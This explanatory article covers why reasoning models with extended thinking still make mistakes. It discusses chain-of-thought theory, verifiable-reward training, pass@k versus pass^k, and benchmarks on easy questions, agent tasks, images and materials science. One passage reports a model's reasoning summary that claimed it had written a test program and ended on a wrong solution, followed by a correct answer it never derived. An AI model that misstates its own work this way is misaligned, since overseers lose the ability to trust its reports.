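# Why AI models make mistakes on complex reasoning even with extended thinking, and what this means for human oversight

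## What does extended thinking change in how a model answers?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Extended thinking is the mode in which it does this at length. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) dates the shift towards such models to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, whose traces anyone could read and whose training recipe other developers could copy. The leading models of late 2026 all offer some form of extended thinking.

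With extended thinking, models solve many hard problems that they miss when they answer immediately. They still make mistakes, and anyone who wants to use their answers without checking each one needs to know which mistakes remain and what would catch them.

The difficulty arises mainly in complex reasoning. A task is complex if it has many steps that depend on one another (a long proof), must satisfy several constraints at once (a hospital rota), or produces a result that nobody can check quickly (an estimate of what a new tax would raise). Many real tasks have more than one of these features.

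### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how this works in the transformer, the network design behind essentially all current large language models. The network turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers, in which every position can draw on the positions before it. It then outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Because of that randomness, a model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another.

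A model has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Suppose a warehouse receives 17 boxes of 24 lamps, 38 lamps arrive broken, and the staff pack the rest in crates of 5. How many crates do they fill? A model that answers at once has to do the multiplication, subtraction and division in a single pass through its layers to produce "74". A model that writes its steps first produces "17 × 24 = 408", then "408 − 38 = 370", then "370 ÷ 5 = 74". Each line needs one small operation, and the model can read the result when it writes the next line. Errors also carry forward. If the first line reads "17 × 24 = 398", the model will get 72 even if it does the next two steps correctly.

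Current models can do a sum this small without writing out the steps, but the limit matters for problems that need many more steps. In a network with 80 layers, for example, a direct answer can use at most 80 layers of successive work. After the model has written 1,000 tokens, the next token can depend on about 80,000 layers of successive work.

Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought, and theorists have worked out how much they add. Without them, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report, the known results place transformers of realistic numerical precision inside TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer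 imitates a simple computer one operation at a time, and the written tokens record what that computer has stored. Most theorists believe that the polynomial-time class is much larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

Researchers widely conjecture that tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles lies outside the complexity class TC⁰. Yet a transformer can solve this problem if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the number of shuffles, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). In that paper's experiments on serial tasks, transformers without written steps either needed very many layers or failed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that written steps add very little to what a transformer can solve if their number grows only with the logarithm of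 the input's length.

These results all show what a network could compute with the right internal settings. They don't show whether training finds those settings, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between the theorems and real trained models a central challenge for the field.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Ordinary language models do better on many problems when a user asks them to work step by step. Developers of reasoning models train them to do this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the usual recipe to DeepSeek-R1. Developers first fine-tune a model on worked examples, so that it learns the form of a reasoning trace, and then apply reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without the worked examples, but training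 was slow, and the traces were poorly structured and mixed several languages.

The reinforcement learning stage uses problems whose final answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, producing a separate trace each time, and the program marks each final answer right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the token sequences that ended in right answers more probable. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

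In its basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer. A trace with a false step that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one, while a trace that is sound until a slip in its last line gets none. Developers can add other rewards, such as for tidy formatting, and some researchers have trained separate models to grade individual steps, but checking the final answer makes the method practical to run on large numbers of problems.

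The FlagEval Team came across a case that shows what such a check lets through. On a word puzzle, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning claimed that the model had written a program to test the candidates, and it ended on a wrong solution. The response then gave the correct answer, which the summary had not mentioned once. A program that compares final answers would have given this full marks. (The team had only Google's summary to go by, so the full trace may have contained more.)

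This kind of training changes the traces. Hu and colleagues write that the model's outputs get shorter in a first phase and longer in a second, as the model begins to plan and re-examine its work. They also cite studies that link good performance to checking intermediate results, backtracking from dead ends, setting sub-goals, and working backwards from the goal. The re-examination may be less useful than it appears, since one study in their survey found that it mostly confirmed what the model had already written and rarely changed the final answer.

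### Longer traces and more traces

Every token of reasoning takes time and costs money, so providers let users set a thinking budget, either as a number of tokens or as a level of effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 takes a token budget, while Gemini 3 takes a thinking level, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy. OpenAI added a "max" level with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, after Anthropic had done the same. At that level, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 15,000 tokens (roughly 10,000 English words) per task on the test suite of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models. A level of effort does not fix the length of a trace, since models tend to reason longer on harder problems at the same setting.

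Sequential scaling uses a larger budget to lengthen a single trace, while parallel scaling uses it to produce several traces for the same problem and select an answer, for instance by majority vote. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) favour sequential scaling because a longer trace can build on earlier ideas and test them. Parallel traces cannot build on one another, but a bad start in one does not spoil the rest. Systems can combine the two methods. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, evaluated OpenAI's o3-preview, OpenAI asked the foundation to set both a number of samples and a level of effort.

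Budget forcing, the crudest form of sequential scaling, comes from s1, an open model released in 2025. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with "Wait", and the model continues, usually by rechecking its assumptions and sometimes by producing a new solution. Metel and colleagues report that two, four or six extensions raised accuracy, but too many sent the model into repetitive loops.

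### Three ways to count successes

Since runs differ, a single percentage can hide a great deal. Single-attempt accuracy is the share of tasks that a model gets right when it answers each of them once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are. If a model solves a given task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

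pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A model's score on a whole test is the average of these values over the tasks. Two models can both have a single-attempt accuracy of 80% but differ in how they fail. The first has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while the second always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The first model's chance of getting at least one of five attempts right (pass@5) is 99.97%, and its chance of getting all five right (pass^5) is 33%. The second model scores 80% on both. Someone who can recognise a right answer should prefer the first model, because five attempts will nearly always include one. The second is better for someone who has to rely on every attempt, provided they can find out which tasks it fails.

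The distinction also matters for understanding what reinforcement learning achieves. Hu and colleagues report a finding by Yue and colleagues that reasoning models beat the original models they were trained from on single-attempt accuracy (pass@1), but that the original models catch up when given many attempts (pass@k with a large k). This suggests that training increases how often a model gives right answers it could already produce. Other researchers dispute that this is all training does, because they have found trained models that produce solutions the original model did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two views can be reconciled, based on experiments with artificial tasks in which reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve only if earlier training had taught it the basic skills.

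### The size of the benefit

The gain from thinking is easiest to see in models that let users lower the thinking effort. The FlagEval Team tested GPT-5, an August 2025 model, at four effort levels on 41 college-level questions and 31 Connections puzzles, in which the player sorts sixteen words into four hidden groups. In September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives scores for a much stronger model at six effort levels. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

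| Effort | GPT-5, college questions | GPT-5, Connections | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (GPT-5: minimal) | 40.9% | 8.1% | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 69.5% | 88.7% | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 76.2% | 93.5% | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 75.6% | 94.4% | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | – | – | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | – | – | 62.7% | 98.6% |

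For GPT-5, most of the gain came with the first step up in reasoning effort, and the difference between medium and high is within run-to-run variation. These problems are now too easy to distinguish between leading models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered all the college questions correctly in a single trial before the end of 2025.

Astra's two columns differ in what the model could keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game) passes on only the notes that the model wrote for that purpose. With this harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max, although the setting with no reasoning effort scored higher than low, which ARC Prize does not explain. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and there the level of effort hardly affected the score. This fits the view of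 the trace as scratch paper, since a model that loses its earlier working has to do it again. However, the second harness also condenses long conversations, so the difference may not come only from the preserved reasoning. Later models have reached the top of this test too, with ARC Prize listing GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026.

As a model uses more tokens, its accuracy usually rises steeply and then levels off, and it levels off later on harder problems. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern across 19 open models. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two older open models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, raising their budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. DeepSeek-R1-32B started at 28.2% accuracy, gained less with each further step, and began to lose accuracy beyond 12,000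 tokens. Some tasks show no gain. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra arrange scattered information into hierarchies. At high effort, the model used 12% more tokens and its mean score changed by −1.0 points, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the widest range of token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 work for millions of tokens and submit as many answers as they produced. The token totals include both the text a model reads and the text it writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million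 added 11.7 points, though on only 12 problems. Larger budgets added about 0.3 points on a software repair test that already allowed 16 million tokens, and about as little on a test of medical conversations.

A user would see smaller gains than these. In half of the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and without that feedback the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, which is closer to pass@k than to single-attempt accuracy. When they instead scored the no-feedback runs by only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most of the tests.

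## How reliable are models with extended thinking today?

Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Anyone who relies on every answer needs pass^k, which requires all k attempts to be correct. For the leading models of late 2026, the two figures still differ, even on questions that most people find easy.

### An exam made of easy questions

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of how consistently models answer basic questions. Its 544 prompts cover 20 skills, including counting objects, simple arithmetic and following a formatting rule. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

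The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without web search or code. Their main score is family pass^4, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of a family's four prompts four times.

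The usual way to estimate a four-run score from six runs of each prompt is to average over all 15 possible choices of four runs. If a model gets one of its six answers wrong, only 5 of the 15 choices leave that answer out, so the prompt gets one-third credit. This partial credit would explain why the best score, 92.4%, does not correspond to a whole number of families out of 136.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol took the first two places, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The first two columns of figures below come from press accounts of the exam, including Faisal's. The last column shows what the family score would be if every answer had the same chance of being right, independently of the others.

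| Model | Right on a single attempt | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. All of the top five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only that a model solve a family at least once. The difference between the two scores, which Kelly and colleagues call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points for the weakest model.

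That 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because one right answer anywhere in a family of four variants seems to be enough. This would explain why even the weakest model reached about 98.7%. If so, a model could get one variant wrong on every run and still score 100%. The gap therefore cannot settle a question Kelly and colleagues raise, whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently.

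The family scores also have some statistical uncertainty because there are only 136 families. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers estimated this uncertainty by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times. A rough calculation gives a margin of 4 or 5 points either side of Astra's score. Astra's lead over Sol could be partly luck, but the gap between the leaders and the weakest models could not.

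### How often the best model gets an easy question wrong

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, concludes that even the best model makes mistakes on roughly one easy question in thirteen when asked repeatedly. However, that figure is the share of prompt families that Astra failed (7.6%), and a model must give 16 right answers to pass a family. On a single attempt, Astra got 2.2% of the prompts wrong, or about one in 45.

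Even one in 45 is probably too high a failure rate for everyday easy questions, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. They used failures that people had shared on social media to work out which skills to test. They then wrote new seed prompts and tried them on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in May and June 2026. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four runs. The seed also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics.

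A random sample of easy questions would give a lower error rate, because it would contain many that none of these models ever misses. The selection also has a smaller effect in the opposite direction, because the top three models played no part in choosing the seeds, so the exam could not include a question that only the newer models get wrong.

People get some of these questions wrong too. According to Faisal, four people answered each seed, and the researchers kept it only if at least three were right. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below all of the top five models. A model that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still be harder to rely on if nobody can predict where it will make them. Kelly and colleagues similarly warn that a model which solves one task but fails a closely related one leaves people unsure where to use it.

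### Sixteen right answers in a row

Suppose that a model gets every answer right with a probability of 99%, and that one error has no bearing on the next. Its chance of giving 16 right answers in a row is then

0.99^16 ≈ 0.85.

A model that is wrong once in a hundred attempts would fail about one family in seven. A high single-attempt score is therefore weak evidence of consistency, which is the standard argument for measuring pass^k.

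However, the formula's predictions are far from the actual results. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so the formula predicts a family score of about 70% (0.978^16), but its actual score was 92.4%. For the formula to give 92.4%, Astra's single-attempt accuracy would have to be 99.5%, an error rate of 0.5%. Its actual error rate was 2.2%, more than four times as high.

The formula fails because errors are not spread evenly over the prompts. Astra answered 3,264 times (544 prompts, six runs each) and was wrong about 72 times. If those errors had been independent, Astra would have lost about 41 of the 136 families, but it lost the equivalent of about ten. That is about seven wrong answers per lost family, so the errors must have clustered in a small number of families. Since Astra attempted each prompt only six times, it must have failed on more than one variant in some families.

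This suggests that many of Astra's mistakes on this exam are systematic errors, which recur in most or all runs of the same prompt. The overall scores cannot prove this, because a model that occasionally makes mistakes on every variant of a few hard families would get similar scores. But if the same number of wrong answers had been randomly and evenly spread over the exam, the family score would have been much lower.

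Clustered errors limit what a user can learn by trying a model out. If a clerk gives a model the same invoice four times and it gets the total right each time, the clerk has good reason to expect the right total a fifth time. But those results are much weaker evidence about the next invoice, which may have its columns in a different order. To find systematic errors, the clerk would have to vary the task, as the exam's families do.

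"Every time" also means only four times here. A model that gets a prompt wrong on one run in ten still has a 66% chance of getting it right four times in a row. An office that runs the same kind of query thousands of times a day will see errors that are too rare to show up in the exam, so the family score overstates how reliable the model would be there.

### What a higher effort setting does for consistency

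More than half of the exam depends on images. Rojas counts 316 prompts with a picture, in 79 families, and 228 with text only, in 57. Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The largest group, 31% of wrong answers, were misjudged positions, directions or paths, and another 23% were miscounts.

The researchers also tested whether more reasoning helps, and found far smaller gains on visual tasks than on tasks with text and symbols. According to press accounts, raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added 42.4 points in mathematics and algorithms and 3.1 points in vision. The mathematics and algorithms category includes tasks such as manipulating symbols by a fixed rule or obeying several constraints at once. Written steps help with such tasks but may do little for a model that has already misread the picture.

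A gain of 42.4 points means a model can be reliable on a class of text problems at one effort setting and unreliable at another. If a company tests a model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money, its tests don't measure how reliable the model is at the setting it uses. More reasoning helps little with images, which account for most of the remaining errors on this exam.

People who work only with text should therefore expect fewer failures than the overall scores suggest, at least at high effort. The exam also barred the models from running code, which would have made many of the counting and symbol tasks easy. On the other hand, every prompt asks for a single answer. Kelly and colleagues left out longer tasks with tools so that the results would reflect the model alone.

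### Consistency when the model has a job to do

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a calendar. The OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley, and other partners created ShellBench, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday personal tasks. The test environment contains chats, receipts and spreadsheets, along with outdated information and phishing attempts. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions.

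The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the everyday tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Overall, the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. These results are far worse than those on Humanity's First Exam, partly because the tasks have many steps, each of which can go wrong, and partly because they contain traps.

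Failure rates varied widely by task. The agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases, recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%, and failed to spot and conceal a confidential token in 18.6%. An average over such tasks is therefore a poor guide to how agents will perform on any one of them. A person who knew only that agents fail about a third of the time would trust them too much with school pickup and perhaps too little with other tasks.

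An agent's reliability also depends on the software that runs the model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in the Pi environment and 38.1% of the time in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but worse in Claude Code. A reliability figure therefore describes the model and software together, and changing either one calls for a new test. The researchers did not test the companies' own consumer products, where results could differ.

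*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2026) argues that a single success rate does not capture several properties that engineers in safety-critical industries measure separately. It distinguishes consistency (whether repeated runs give the same result), robustness (whether the agent still works when conditions change), predictability (whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Two agents with the same success rate can differ on all four. An agent that fails on one recognisable type of task is easier to manage than one that fails equally often but at random, and an agent that mistakenly delays an email is less dangerous than one that mistakenly deletes it.

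The researchers derived twelve metrics from these four properties and applied them to 14 models on two benchmarks. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The models they tested predate the GPT-6 family. Later evidence is somewhat more favourable, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models on the exam over the preceding six months. But the exam covers only consistency and one form of robustness, on short questions, so it does not contradict the earlier finding about agents.

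### Mostly right and completely right

The answers discussed so far were either right or wrong. Much professional work, such as a valuation or a recommendation to a board, requires a long answer with many parts, and a model can get most of them right. Whether that makes the model reliable depends on how much credit a partly right answer deserves.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, July 2026) measured this difference directly, using 615 questions from 238 business school cases in eighteen disciplines. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker at its stock market flotation, including the effect of a sharp fall in the currency. Another asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who does not fit its collaborative culture.

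For each question, Patel and colleagues turned the instructor's solution into a checklist. A language model then compared each answer with the checklist, item by item. To test this automatic grading, three trained people wrote their own checklists for some of the questions and graded answers before seeing any of the automatic results.

Patel and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. Standard scoring measures the share of checklist items the answer covers. Complete Answer scoring gives credit only if the answer covers every item.

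| Model | Share of checklist items met | Share of answers that met every item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

These models are older than those in Google's exam, and their successors may do better. The drop from the first column to the second follows the same arithmetic as pass^k, with checklist items in place of runs. If a checklist had six independent items and a model met each one 88.4% of the time, it would meet all six about 48% of the time. The stricter score also separates the models more clearly, with 17.6 points between the best and worst, compared with 6.8 on the first measure.

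Which score to use depends on how the answer will be used. The 88% is relevant to an analyst who treats the answer as a draft and knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing. The 50% matters more to someone who forwards the answer unread, because they won't know whether it is in the half that is incomplete. Patel and colleagues describe the models' outputs as drafts rather than verdicts.

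Still, the lower figure overstates how often the models fail in a way that matters. An answer can miss a checklist item without saying anything false, and a good analyst might leave out the same item. On open-ended questions, an instructor's solution is one defensible answer among several. Patel and colleagues regard Complete Answer scoring as a conservative lower bound for this reason. They also found that fewer than 7% of the questions were missed by all three models, and conclude that the models usually have the knowledge and that their main difficulty is giving complete answers.

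The opposite problem arises when one item in a task matters more than all the rest. On ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that produced the correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. Such an attempt would get a nearly perfect score on an equally weighted checklist. A scoring scheme for unreviewed work would have to fail any attempt that misses certain items, however well it does on the others.

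### Beside the hardest mathematics

Results on research-level mathematics are quite different. In June 2026, the First Proof project asked AI systems for full proofs of a batch of research problems without published solutions. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups took part, and Scientific American reported the outcome under the title *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. There were three problems that none of the four systems solved. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician on the team from ETH Zurich, told Nature that in some of these cases the systems seemed to lack one more unexpected idea that the human solution uses to close the last gap.

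Three months later, a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The problems ask for a final answer that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problems.

Models from the same family score about as well on problems that occupy specialists for days (97.6%) as on easy questions about coffee mugs and neon signs (97.8%). This is partly because the easy exam consists largely of pictures and was built from known weaknesses. It is also because mathematics often needs only one success. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can reject nine bad attempts and accept the tenth. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous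 open question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of what models can now achieve, but we can't tell from such a result how many attempts failed along the way. A person who asks a model to read a sign usually asks only once and has no such program to check the answer.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these scores depend on answer keys, which contain errors. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw them in training. These errors distort comparisons between two scores on the same test less, because they lower both scores.

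In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Astra's 97.6% score is on this corrected set, which matters because a score that high would have meant little on a test with many faulty problems.

Humanity's Last Exam has a similar weakness. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology questions with the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. A chemist who answered every question correctly could score as little as 71% against this answer key. The exam's expert reviewers had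 spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to do a full accuracy check.

Tests made of difficult questions are especially prone to wrong answer keys, because a question with a wrong key always looks difficult. Suppose researchers write 100 questions, two of which have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the others correctly. If the researchers keep only the questions the model appears to miss, they will keep both faulty ones and about ten good ones, raising the share of wrong keys from 2% to about 17%.

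A wrong answer key also looks like a systematic error, because the model gives the same correct answer on every run and the grader rejects it every time. Humanity's First Exam guards against this by requiring three of four people to agree with the key for each seed prompt. If the keys for the three variants are less reliable, a few wrong ones would greatly affect the results of the top-scoring models. Astra fell short by the equivalent of only ten families, so five wrong keys in five different families could account for half of its apparent failures.

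## Which kinds of mistake does more thinking leave in place?

Extra reasoning helped little on the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam. Written steps let a model work out what follows from the information it has, so when some of that information is missing or wrong, more steps only carry the error further.

Mistakes that remain after extended thinking can be grouped by what the model lacks. It may lack a correct reading of the input, a fact, or a premise needed to answer the question. It may also overlook how a problem differs from a well-known one, or misjudge what the person asking wants. Each gap needs a different remedy. For example, looking up a fact doesn't help a model that has misread a chart.

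### A wrong reading of a picture

In one test, an AI agent had to count the enclosed regions in a picture of a network. If the network is connected and its lines meet only at nodes, Euler's formula gives the answer:

enclosed regions = edges − nodes + 1.

The agent found 67 edges and 56 nodes, and answered 12. The picture contained 77 edges and 68 nodes, so the right answer was 10. The agent's formula and arithmetic were correct, so someone who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

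*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and the benchmark it comes from, ActiveVision. The paper traces such errors to how current models take in images. The software converts a picture once into a fixed sequence of visual tokens. The model can shift its attention among those tokens as it reasons, but it has no built-in step for returning to the picture the way a person looks again at a spot they are unsure about.

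ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five pictures each, such as counting the loops in a tangle of ropes, following one line through many crossings, or finding the shapes that differ between two panels. Positions and outlines are irregular, so no short description in words would contain the answer. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, scoring 10.6% at its highest effort setting, and it got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

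More reasoning hardly helped. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6%, but also raised its cost per picture nearly a hundredfold. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% when the researchers left out the picture. Fable 5 scored no higher at 31 times the cost.

The models' wrong answers suggest why more reasoning didn't fix these mistakes. On tasks that involve following a path, the models usually lost it within the first one or two steps, rather than through a gradual build-up of errors. When comparing panels, GPT-5.5 became more consistent with extra reasoning but no better at seeing differences. Without reasoning, it missed 73% of the real differences and reported a difference in 21% of the identical panels. At medium reasoning effort and above, it answered "none" nearly every time, so it missed every real difference and raised no false alarms.

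Tools helped more. When Zhang and colleagues let agents write their own image-analysis code, the agents solved between 24.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 50.6% (Fable 5) of the items. Most of the gain came on tasks where a program can crop and measure shapes. But the agents often failed to detect errors in their code. In one hedge maze, the code labelled a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted a route that ran through the hedge.

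Scores did not improve steadily from one model version to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 solved two of the 85 items and its predecessor solved four, too few to rank them. The GPT-6 models were not tested on ActiveVision, but they read most of the simpler pictures in Humanity's First Exam correctly. ActiveVision also concentrates on tasks that models find hard, so a score of 10.6% is weak evidence of how often a model would misread an ordinary invoice. The score is more relevant to work that consists of scanning, tracing or comparing, such as checking a wiring diagram.

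### A fact the model never learned

A model that lacks a fact can sometimes derive it from others. If it can't, longer reasoning gives it more room to construct a plausible substitute. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3, then its strongest reasoning model, made more false claims than the older o1 on a set of questions about people. It also made more true claims, because it made more claims overall.

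In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on 330 multiple-choice problems from materials research. In most of them, the model has to predict the result of a real experiment, which the researchers withheld. One problem concerns carbon-fibre composites with yarns braided in four, five, six or seven directions. It gives the strength of all four designs at a braiding angle of 20 degrees, and of all but the six-directional design at 40 degrees. The model has to predict the missing value.

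At 20 degrees, the six-directional design was about 2% weaker than the five-directional one (496 against 507 megapascals). At 40 degrees, the five-directional design measured 290. If the ratio stayed the same, the missing six-directional value would be about 284, and the nearest answer option is 250. The model whose answer Chen and colleagues print chose 250. The laboratory measured 328. Someone who knew how the extra yarns behave at steeper angles might have done better, but the numbers in the question don't show this.

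GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% at its highest effort setting, the best result among the general-purpose models. The five general-purpose models in the detailed analysis all failed the same 129 problems, and on 81 of those, at least three models gave the same wrong answer. They may have drawn the same plausible inference from the same incomplete information, though a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

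Most of the problems have more than one correct option. When a model got one of these wrong, 83% of the time its answer included at least one finding that the study did not support. About half of the wrong answers contained every correct option plus at least one incorrect one. Claude Opus 5.5 chose 3.03 options on average, while the answer key had 2.33.

Astra added unsupported options to a complete answer on 19% of these problems, compared with 35–49% for the other four models. It more often left out something true. On a problem about a copper composite, it calculated one contribution to the material's strength but did not infer the total, writing that "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established", although one of them was correct. This is progress since o3 for users who would rather an answer leave something out than make something up.

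Chen and colleagues also tried to supply the missing knowledge. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on text that came mostly from 2.1 million materials papers, and then on practice questions. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, level with Astra's, while its average on six general tests rose only from 79.0% to 79.8%. This suggests the model had lacked knowledge more than general reasoning ability.

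However, the training also changed how the model answered. Afterwards, it added unsupported options to a complete answer on only 5% of the problems. An incomplete answer gets half credit and an answer with a wrong option gets none, so a model can gain points just by choosing more cautiously. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the added knowledge.

Each model ran only at its highest reasoning setting, so the results can't show how much thinking helped. The models also had no search tool, which would have found many of the published results but not the unpublished laboratory work behind some problems. Chen and colleagues report no human score, and an expert without access to the literature would miss some of these questions too.

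### The familiar version of the problem

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and only one of them, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. This takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold the farmer and all three, one crossing is enough. A model that follows the familiar solution will still ferry the goat back and forth, and it may write out all seven crossings without error.

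*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses why models keep to learned patterns when the situation has changed. One explanation is that next-token training rewards models for completing common patterns, whether or not they have thought the problem through. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the written steps make the model more likely to produce a solution resembling those in its training data. In 2025, his laboratory found that replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task.

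If he is right, more thinking will not reliably fix the problem, because the extra steps may also belong to the familiar solution. In an early test of o1, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that it handled rare variants of common tasks much better than earlier models did, but still did better when the task or the answer was common.

The same year, researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning grade-school word problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. Models scored lower on the variants. This test differs slightly from the altered river puzzle, because a new name or number doesn't change the method of solution and a bigger boat does. Humanity's First Exam also keeps the logic of its variants the same, so the newest models' high family scores do not show that they would notice the bigger boat.

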